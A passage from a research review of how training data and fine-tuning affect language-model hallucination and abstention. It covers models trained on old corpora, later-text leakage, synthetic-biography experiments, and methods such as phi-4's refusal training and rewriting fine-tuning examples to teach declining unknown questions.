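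Luo and colleagues used bits per byte, which is a model's loss on a text divided by ln 2 and by the text's length in bytes. Unlike perplexity, this measure allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently. For the base version of TypewriterLM, the average rose from 1.24 for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model used for comparison, it stayed fairly flat across the same decades. The old models therefore respond differently to events after their cutoffs, although modern vocabulary may account for some of the increase.

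Luo and colleagues then asked about 1,744 of the events. Each question began "Do you know about the following event" and requested an explanation and the year "if so", which made it easy to say no. Under the strict standard, a response had to give the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Last year of corpus | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
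|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsule also failed on nearly every event from the period its training text covers, so its strange replies about airplanes and computers are weak evidence of how it handles missing knowledge.

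For later events, the figures measure how much modern text got into the corpora, not how often the models abstained. The grading model gave zero points to both a false explanation and a plain "no", so when talkie scored zero on about 99% of events after 1930, it might have declined every time or invented something every time. Regrading the same responses with a separate category for abstention would provide the abstention recall that these experiments lack.

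### Later text in old corpora

Corpora of old text nearly always contain some modern text, because libraries add notes and publishers add new introductions. A smaller, earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, but dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed it in 1933. Levine and colleagues report that the larger version can correctly give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

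Luo and colleagues traced some of this leakage in TypewriterLM's corpus to serials, publications issued in installments over many years. Their filter used a single date for each source, and for a serial this could be the year it began. One volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, therefore brought in a passage about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An earlier version of TypewriterLM also contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

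Because of leakage, researchers can't use the cutoff date alone to decide which questions a model should decline. If talkie correctly names Roosevelt, its corpus contained the information it needed, so it would be a mistake to count the answer as a failure to abstain.

Fragments of later text can also produce answers that are partly true and partly invented. Asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered November 27, 1918. The passage that Luo and colleagues found gives October 18, and the usual date is October 28. The model probably got the year from leaked text and made up the month and day. A model trained without leaked text might have declined to answer because the question was unfamiliar, so a little leakage could cause more confident errors than no leakage.

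### A benchmark with questions to decline

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rewards abstention. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question describes a historical setting. For 62 of them, the right answer is "insufficient information". One of these asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a radio handbook published in 1924, but ferrite rod antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

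Underwood and colleagues combine these 62 questions with 172 questions about knowledge and inference into a single score, and don't report results for the 62 separately. The combined score still allows some conclusions. The table gives it for models that wrote their own answers, along with the score a program would get by always replying "insufficient information".

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
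| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 |
| Always "insufficient information" | 26.5 |
| Talkie, post-trained | 22.6 |
| Talkie, base | 20.3 |

Gemini lost only about 4 points out of 234, so it answered at least 57 of the 62 correctly. Talkie earned about 53 points in total, less than the program that always abstains, though the difference is within the margin of error. It therefore missed at least 9 of the 62 and quite possibly many more. Some of these failures may have little to do with confidence. Underwood and colleagues note that talkie struggles with complicated instructions, which included the option of replying "insufficient information".

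The antenna question also tests different abilities in the two kinds of model. A modern model can use the date engineers developed the antenna to infer that a book from 1924 couldn't describe it. Talkie's training text probably never mentions the term, so Talkie has to treat its unfamiliarity as a reason to decline. Training on more text can therefore make a model better at abstaining, even if the additional text contains no admissions of ignorance.

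Underwood and colleagues also scored some models on whether they assigned the highest probability to the correct one of several prepared answers. On the same combined group of questions, talkie's base version chose correctly 44.0% of the time and its modern twin 34.1%. Since the twins differ mainly in their training text, this is the best-controlled comparison of corpora in any of these studies. But most of the questions in the group are not about abstention, and talkie had the advantage of more training text from the period.

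The post-trained version of talkie scored 25.1%, nearly 19 points below the base version. Post-training may have made the model less likely to answer "insufficient information", or it may have damaged its performance on the other questions. The team's Hugging Face collection, talkie-lm, includes only a base version of the modern twin, so the post-trained talkie can't be compared with a modern equivalent.

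### Which questions the source books treat as normal

Most existing examples for training a base model to act as an assistant contain modern knowledge, so the builders of these models made their own from old books. Levine and colleagues used etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. Their sources included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and a book of practical formulas from 1914.

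Reference books such as cookbooks, etiquette manuals and encyclopedias have a regular structure that makes it easy to extract questions and answers. They also contain very few questions that their authors couldn't answer. A cookbook leaves out dishes whose recipes have been lost, and an encyclopedia covers only subjects its contributors could write about. An assistant trained on these books therefore learns to treat questions as normally having an answer in the books.

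Almost every question that Luo and colleagues generated for TypewriterLM comes with an answer, as with the K2 Team's generated questions. To keep modern language out of TypewriterLM, they took each response from a passage written before 1914 and then had a model write an instruction to go with it. For example, a passage about addressing a bishop can produce the question "How should I address a bishop?" The method would not produce a question about addressing an astronaut, because no passage covers that.

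TypewriterLM's definitions of words show the effect. When asked for the meaning of "matches", a version trained on about 1,000 examples gave "the act of matching or adjusting", without mentioning the kind used to light a fire. It defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". Both words have several meanings, and a person might ask which one the questioner meant, but the model's answers, like dictionary entries, didn't include that question.

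The same version was also trained on 30 longer conversations, half from catechisms and literary dialogues and half from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864. A catechism is an extreme case of text without unanswerable questions, because the church has settled every answer in advance and the pupil repeats it. Parliamentary debates can leave questions unanswered, since a minister may say that he has no information, but they supplied only 15 of the 1,030 examples.

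Breen also believes that the source books shaped talkie's manner. He writes that the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, but the assistant seems more late Victorian. This is one tester's impression, and talkie's behavior as an assistant can't be attributed to old text alone. Levine and colleagues went on to train talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge how well it followed instructions, and then trained it on conversations with another Claude model. After reinforcement learning, the earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article. A judge that rewards helpful responses may also have trained talkie to answer when it should decline.

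Breen suggests post-training talkie on other kinds of writing, including the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. He expects each kind to produce a different sense of what counts as a coherent question and answer. Court records would be a useful contrast to etiquette manuals for studying abstention, because a witness who is asked about something they didn't see is supposed to say so.

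## Experiments that vary which facts a model sees and how often

Talkie got Hitler's first name wrong although newspapers had printed it for years, so missing text can't explain every confident error. To study how the frequency of a fact affects what a model writes, researchers invent people, write biographies of them and control how often each biography appears in training. The biographies contain no admissions of ignorance, so if the rate of false statements changes with the mix of facts, a scarcity of admissions can't be the cause of the change. But a model trained only on these biographies has no examples of declining to answer, so the experiments can't show how many errors such examples would have prevented.

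### Facts that appear only once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns tested Kalai and Vempala's bound, by which a calibrated model hallucinates at least about as often as the singleton rate. They gave each true fact a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts get many copies and most get few. The chance that a fact gets more than x copies is

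$$P(\text{copies} > x) = x^{-\gamma}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

where γ is the shape parameter. At γ = 1, one fact in ten gets more than ten copies, and at γ = 2, one in a hundred does. Miao and Kearns then drew training examples at random from the pile of copies. A small γ gave them training sets full of repeated facts, and a large γ gave them sets in which nearly every fact appeared once.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A bigram model trained on two films by the same director can start with one film and finish with the genre and year of the other. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. This share could stay below the singleton rate because the models also became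 less calibrated.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5 and two of GPT-2 on biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gave an invented person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when the singleton rate was low.

Their training data also covered fewer people. A training set of 10,000 examples with a singleton rate of 15.5% can contain at most 5,775 different biographies, because every biography that isn't a singleton appears at least twice. At a rate of 99.8%, the same number of examples covers nearly 10,000.

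### Why a less calibrated model can hallucinate less

A calibrated model must give some probability to statements it hasn't seen, and most of that probability goes to false statements. Moving that probability to facts from the training data makes the model more truthful but less accurate at imitating the source of its training text.

Miao and Kearns produced this shift by repetition. They trained T5-Small on a set with a singleton rate of 27.65%, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each for the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The extra copies account for most of the drop. Repeating 500 of 10,000 biographies ten times adds 4,500 copies, which make up 31% of the new training text. If 31% of the model's output correctly reproduced those biographies and the rest was as before, its hallucination rate would fall by 31%.

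This gain depends on the model choosing the subject. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote unprompted. When they instead supplied a name and had the model complete a sentence such as "[Name]'s birthday is", its error rate fell slightly after the repetition began and then leveled off. Without the repetition, the error rate kept falling. People who ask a chatbot a question have already chosen the subject, so they gain little from a model that tends to write about the 500 people who appear repeatedly in its training text.

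Repeating examples late in training worked for T5 but raised the hallucination rate of GPT-2, which has the decoder-only design of most current chatbots. Repeating them at the start of training cut GPT-2's rate by only 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages made little difference to any of the four models.

Miao and Kearns conclude that removing duplicates from a corpus isn't always beneficial. But according to the research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce its training text, and careful deduplication often improves its overall performance. Identical copies are also a poor way to teach facts. In a test from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 invented facts one after another. When trained on repeated statements, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19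 facts at the end, compared with 36.8% when trained on varied examples. A builder who wants a model to retain a fact may do better to keep several documents that state it differently than to copy one of them.

### Noise that hides rare facts

Poor calibration can also increase hallucination. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differentially private training, a method for training on sensitive text such as medical records, in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. The method limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. Smaller values of a parameter, ε, give a stronger privacy guarantee.

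Ramesh and colleagues rebuilt the bigram experiment with statements that linked a person, a food and a place. Their 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places allowed 25,000 statements, of which they declared 2,000 true. The model trained on 200 examples and then wrote 3,000 statements. Repeating some training examples ten times lowered the hallucination rate modestly and unevenly, while adding noise to the model's counts raised it steadily. Repetition moves probability toward combinations in the training data, while noise spreads it over combinations that are not there. The hallucination rate therefore depends on the direction of the miscalibration as well as its size.

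VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model pretrained with ε = 2, showed a similar pattern. Each model wrote the text of a Wikipedia article from its title, and another model checked the claims against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
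| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B, private | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice its size, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but trained on newer data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. The science result is still striking because VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which can't have trained on those articles. GPT-2 XL was released in 2019, and Wikipedia's editors created the articles after 2020.

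Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, over 15 passes through the data, to find out how much repetition private training needs. When trained without noise, the pretrained model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency.

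Their other fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on abstention. GPT-J, a model from 2021, wrote articles about AI products that mostly didn't exist when its pretraining data was collected. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims passed the check. After ordinary fine-tuning on the real articles, 37.7% passed, and after private fine-tuning, 33.8% passed at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. In every condition the model filled its articles with claims, most of them unsupported. It wrote no less confidently about the products when facts were left out of its training or obscured by noise, though a request for an encyclopedia article gave it little opportunity to decline.

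### Confidence about people the model has never seen

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how this behavior developed. They trained small models from scratch, typically with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes. To separate knowledge from memorized sentences, they tested each person's attributes in wordings the model had not seen for that person.

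The model learned in three stages. It first quickly learned how common each birthplace, employer and other attribute was in the whole population. Its performance then stopped improving for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

When the model began to recall some people's attributes, it also began to confidently predict wrong ones for strangers, people who weren't in its training data. Until then, it had spread its probability for strangers over the possible values according to how common they were. Confident wrong predictions can give a higher loss than a uniform guess. For example, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability has a loss of 5.9 on a stranger's birthday, but if it puts half its probability on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is 6.6.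 Zucchet and colleagues found that the models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had trained on, and further training could use this difference to teach them to abstain.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the model could learn from the frequent ones how to look up an attribute by name. But it then learned facts about the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by training first on a subset of people and then on everyone equally. Some repetition therefore helps a model learn rare facts too, if they get enough exposure later.

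### New facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples can also contain facts that a model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how such examples affect PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each of a large set of factual questions 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different proportions of unknown facts.

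The next table shows the percentage of test questions that the model answered correctly after training on only one kind of fact. The last two columns cover the questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. "Early" means training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and "late" means it stopped after 50 passes.

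| Facts in fine-tuning, by the model's earlier answers | All questions, early | All questions, late | Well-known, early | Well-known, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training on unknown facts for 50 passes cost the model over 40% of the answers it had known best. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Over all their mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy closely followed

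$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model had learned to reproduce, as shares of the training set. The harm spread to seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0. When training stopped early, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference.

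These figures come from one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). Training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak, while training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

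The 2024 paper had suggested that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real ones, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the models, so training on either should have produced the habit. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by at most 4 when they had codes. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell more as the invented names became more like real ones, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points at four increasing levels of resemblance.

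They attribute the loss to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. They largely prevented this by penalizing the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, which reduced the loss to about 2 points. The model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

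This is good evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't rule out that they also learn a habit of answering unfamiliar questions. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model had once answered correctly. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still become more likely to make up a country for a place it has never encountered.

The effect of new facts also depends on how they are mixed with known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. When every person in the training questions about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it knew fell by more than half. Keeping some known people among those questions made the drop considerably smaller. Even a small number of new facts seriously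 reduced accuracy if no known facts of the same type accompanied them. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name in the question. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they fine-tuned their small models on new people, but attention hardly changed, and they attributed the loss to the layers that store facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this second explanation better, since training only those layers did as much damage as training the whole model.

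### How models fill in unfamiliar answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did test unfamiliar questions. Their idea is that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training example, but it can lower its loss by learning which responses such examples usually get. The best it can do without using the content of the question is

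$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where s_i is the target response for example i and 𝓛 is the loss. For ordinary fine-tuning, this "blind guess" is simply the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. Guessing half B and half C gives the lowest loss on the unfamiliar questions in the second model's training set,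 at 0.69 per question compared with 1.39 for an even spread.

Rewards had a corresponding effect in reinforcement learning, where the model could also abstain. It gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters was worth −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

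This result connects the frequency of facts with the scarcity hypothesis. If pretraining works the same way, a model's default response to an unfamiliar subject depends on what its corpus contains about other unfamiliar subjects. That text is nearly always confident, as it is in obituaries. Admissions of ignorance about familiar subjects would do little to change this default. Kang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so extending their result to pretraining is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues observed in models trained from scratch.

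### Adding rare books to a corpus

Adding local histories to a corpus can raise its singleton rate, the share of examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus. These books list the vicars, millers and schoolteachers of small villages, and no other source repeats most of these facts. If a corpus has 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, and the books add 10 million examples, nine-tenths of them singletons, the rate rises to 29 million out of 110 million, or 26%.

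The model can now answer some questions about these villages, but how many depends on what it retains from a single reading. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model learns which names and dates are typical well before it learns which belong to whom. After a single reading, it could therefore be able to write a convincing list of vicars for any village, including villages whose histories it has never read. Training on text that covers more subjects may therefore lead the model to give confident wrong answers about more subjects.

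Training methods that use less computation could make this worse. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pretraining with four-bit numbers, one such method, slows the learning of rare facts.

However, leaving the books out wouldn't make the model abstain. GPT-J wrote at length about products it had never read about, and got fewer claims right than after training on them. Adding the history of one of these villages probably helps someone who was going to ask about it anyway. The risk is in questions about neighboring subjects, where the model has learned the form of an answer but not the facts.

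Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested their prediction that facts which appear only once help a model make discoveries. They fine-tuned two models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, to propose materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the models correctly proposed more materials that had entered a database after the training data was collected. The trend held when every training set contained the same number of different element combinations, so variety alone didn't explain it. But on new examples from the same period as the training data, hallucinations rose along with correct proposals. Training for three or five passes instead of one flattened the relationship, so repetition seems to limit both hallucinations and correct proposals.

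Adding text about popular subjects can make a model confuse less popular subjects with them. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that when two pieces of knowledge compete, the hallucination rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of how many times more popular one is than the other. Raising that ratio from 10 to 100 would thus add as many errors as raising it from 100 to 1,000. If the builder instead added more books about London, the model might give facts about London when asked about a village with a similar name.

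The experiments suggest two ways to reduce the harm. A builder could look for other documents that state the same facts in different words, such as census records and newspaper notices. The result from Dang and colleagues suggests mixing obscure facts with familiar ones of the same type, for example training on lists of bishops alongside lists of vicars. Both would preserve more coverage than discarding the books.

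### From invented biographies to real corpora

Invented biographies give researchers exact control over what a model has seen, but they differ from real text in ways that affect these results. Real facts often help predict one another, as a village's parish, county and local surnames do, so a model can get some of them right without having read them. An invented person's birthplace doesn't help predict their employer. The choice of names also affects the results. Kaplan and colleagues reduced a 39-point loss to almost zero by replacing names with codes.

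The amount of training differs too. Gekhman and colleagues saw the worst damage after 50 passes through a small dataset, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually makes only a few. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, accuracy on well-known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak, about half the loss in their controlled experiment. Pretraining differs even more from these experiments because it mixes new facts with a great deal of other text. *What the Loss Curve Misses* comes closer to pretraining by inserting invented biographies between real web pages.

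*LUMOS* (2026) searches OLMo 2's entire pretraining data for the names of people, places and academic concepts, and compares the model's behavior on the most frequent names with its behavior on names that occur exactly once. This tests rare subjects, which are not quite the same as rare facts. A corpus may contain a politician's name a million times but give her birthday only once.

In at least one practical task, how common a concept is barely predicts how often models invent answers about it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether recent models could supply the code numbers for medical concepts, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. But the researchers counted the concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in the models' training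 data. Doctors write "hypertension" far more often than they write its code, so a model could read about a common disease thousands of times and see its code only once.

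## Experiments that add or rewrite admissions of ignorance

Researchers were adding unanswerable questions to training data well before ChatGPT. SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, gave a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it. The paragraph always contained the answer, so training on SQuAD gave a system no examples of when to abstain. In 2018 the Stanford researchers released SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that looked answerable but had no answer in the paragraph. These questions made up about half of the new test, so a system that always answered could score no more than about 50%. The researchers retrained existing systems on the enlarged data, and the best of them scored 66%, down from 86% on the original test. People scored about 89% on the new test.

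Newer systems overtook the human score within two years, so models can learn from examples to abstain when they are given a passage to check. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such passage, so anyone who wants to train it to abstain first has to find out which questions it can answer correctly.

### Phi-4's refusals

Microsoft's developers write that they used pretraining to pack as much information as possible into phi-4 and post-training to teach the model its limits. Without that post-training, they say, phi-4 "would almost never admit to ignorance". For example, it would make up a plausible name if asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player.

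Phi-4's developers began with trivia questions and had the model answer each one several times to estimate how often it was right. For every question, OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, a bogus version of the question and a refusal to answer the bogus version. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" could become the same question about an invented person, Edgar Greenwood. In supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 learned to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and to refuse the questions it usually got wrong and all the bogus ones.

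The developers then used preference training. If phi-4 had ever answered a question correctly, they trained it to prefer the correct answer to a refusal. If it had ever answered wrongly, they trained it to prefer a refusal to the wrong answer. Both rules applied to questions it got sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a correct answer ranked above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. The training used only the first five tokens of each response, which is roughly where it becomes clear whether the model is answering or refusing.

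This took little data, since examples of this kind and safety examples together made up about 1% of the pairs in one round of preference training and 5% in the next.

Microsoft tracked the effect on SimpleQA, whose obscure questions phi-4 can rarely answer. The model declined more of them as post-training went on, but its score fell from 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0 at the end, and the base model had scored higher than the finished one. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Microsoft illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that gets 6% right and 94% wrong, which scores 6.0. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions, and gets 3% right and 3% wrong, its score drops to about 5.7, even though it has eliminated nearly all of its wrong answers.

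The finished Phi-4 model still sometimes invented a biography when asked who someone with a plausible name was. This is surprising because the bogus questions about people like Edgar Greenwood were so similar. The model had learned to refuse many obscure trivia questions, but it had not learned to reliably detect when a person was unfamiliar to it.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, also labels questions by whether a model can answer them correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a version that replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" for every training question the model gets wrong. This requires questions with known answers, which ordinary web text doesn't supply.

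Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, found a way to do without one. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to a model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on a billion tokens of ordinary text from the Pile. Under the new objective, whenever the model's favorite token was wrong, part of the reward for the actual next token went to the new token instead. That part was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

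where p_correct is the probability the model gave to the actual next token and p_max is the probability it gave to its favorite. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" 40% and "France" 10%. Then λ is 0.375, and training pushes the model toward giving "France" 62.5% and the new token 37.5%. If "France" is already the favorite, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the model from using the new token at all.

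The next table shows the results for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, on three tests of factual knowledge. The figures are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Correct before | False before | Correct after | False after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
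| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA the model lost no correct answers. On PopQA it lost 15 of its 35.5 points, or over 40% of its correct answers, although Cohen and colleagues describe the losses outside TriviaQA as small.

They also trained Mistral on the same sample of the Pile with the usual objective, and its scores hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from the new objective, which used the model's own errors to teach it where to abstain, and not from the text.

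Ordinary pretraining seems to have given Mistral a usable signal of its own uncertainty, but not a tendency to decline questions when uncertain. In one comparison, the researchers took the original Mistral, without the extra training, sampled several answers to each question, and accepted an answer only if more than half of the samples agreed in meaning. This gave 24.1% false answers on TriviaQA and 9.3% on PopQA, with about as many correct answers as the retrained model.

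Every question in these tests has an answer, so the tests don't show whether the method helps with questions that have false premises or lack context. The method also failed in the two smallest models the researchers tried, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. Their predictions became nearly random for part of the training.

This pretraining experiment added no human admissions of ignorance to the corpus, so it provides little evidence about whether such text would help. A follow-up could test this by keeping the usual training objective and inserting admissions into the same sample of the Pile, in one version after questions that Mistral gets wrong and in another after randomly chosen questions. Comparing the two would separate the effect of having more admissions from the effect of placing them after questions Mistral gets wrong.

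### Rewriting 1,600 fine-tuning examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison, but in supervised fine-tuning. (They are not the team that built TypewriterLM.) They used four open base models with one to seven billion parameters, and 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, to find out which examples affect abstention most and what happens if someone changes them.

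To find the examples, they calculated an influence score. They collected 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly ones with unknown answers or false premises, and had another model write a short abstention for each. Let f be the average log-probability that the model being studied gives to those abstentions. The influence of a training example z is then

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

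The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the model's loss on z changes as its parameters change, and ∇f does the same for the abstentions. The matrix H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, so parameter changes that would disrupt what the model has learned from other examples count for less. A positive score predicts that giving z slightly more weight in training would make the abstentions more likely, and a negative score predicts that it would make them less likely.

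One example with a positive score asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is that a fictional character doesn't have one. An example with a negative score asks whether "Luxaeterna" by Aquaria and "Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know?" The response contains no admission of ignorance and confidently compares the two in terms so vague that they would fit almost any music.

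Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which they call helpful, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which they call harmful. Each group is 2.5% of the data. They deleted a group, doubled its weight, or replaced each of its responses with one of 80 stock abstentions. After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order.

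Neither deleting nor doubling training examples reliably made the models abstain more. Deleting the harmful examples should have done so, but the effects were small and unstable, and some were in the opposite direction. Using more examples or heavier weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses increased abstention in all four models. The table gives abstention recall in percent.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
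|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting 3,200 examples made the increase in abstention larger, and rewriting 800 made it smaller. Replacing the responses with cheerful promises to comply made the models abstain less.

The column for random examples matters most for the scarcity hypothesis. Those models were trained on as many admissions of ignorance as the models in the last two columns, but their recall rose by at most 5.5 points, while the better choice of examples raised recall by 14 to 21 points. Most of the difference came from where the abstentions were placed, as in the theory.

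### Why rewriting worked and deletion didn't

The influence score predicts the effect of slightly changing the weight of one example. Deleting 1,600 examples at once is a much larger change, so the prediction may not hold. This explains why deletion was unreliable, but not why rewriting the same examples worked so well.

Luo and colleagues found that examples at both ends of the ranking tend to involve questions that can't be answered. In many of the harmful examples, the response answers anyway. Deleting such an example removes the bad response but doesn't show the model how to decline, and thousands of other examples still teach it to answer whatever it is asked. Rewriting the response shows the model how to decline the same question. When the researchers recalculated the scores with the new responses, the harmful examples' scores changed sign and moved further than those of any other group.

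They then tried a more obvious way of choosing examples. A model's internal activity differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, and they picked the training questions where this signal was strongest. Adding abstentions there had much less effect, probably because many of those examples already had abstaining responses. Adding an abstention helped most on questions that needed one and didn't already have it.

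This is some evidence for correcting the made-up answers among K2-V2's generated pairs instead of deleting the pairs, though the experiment covered only fine-tuning.

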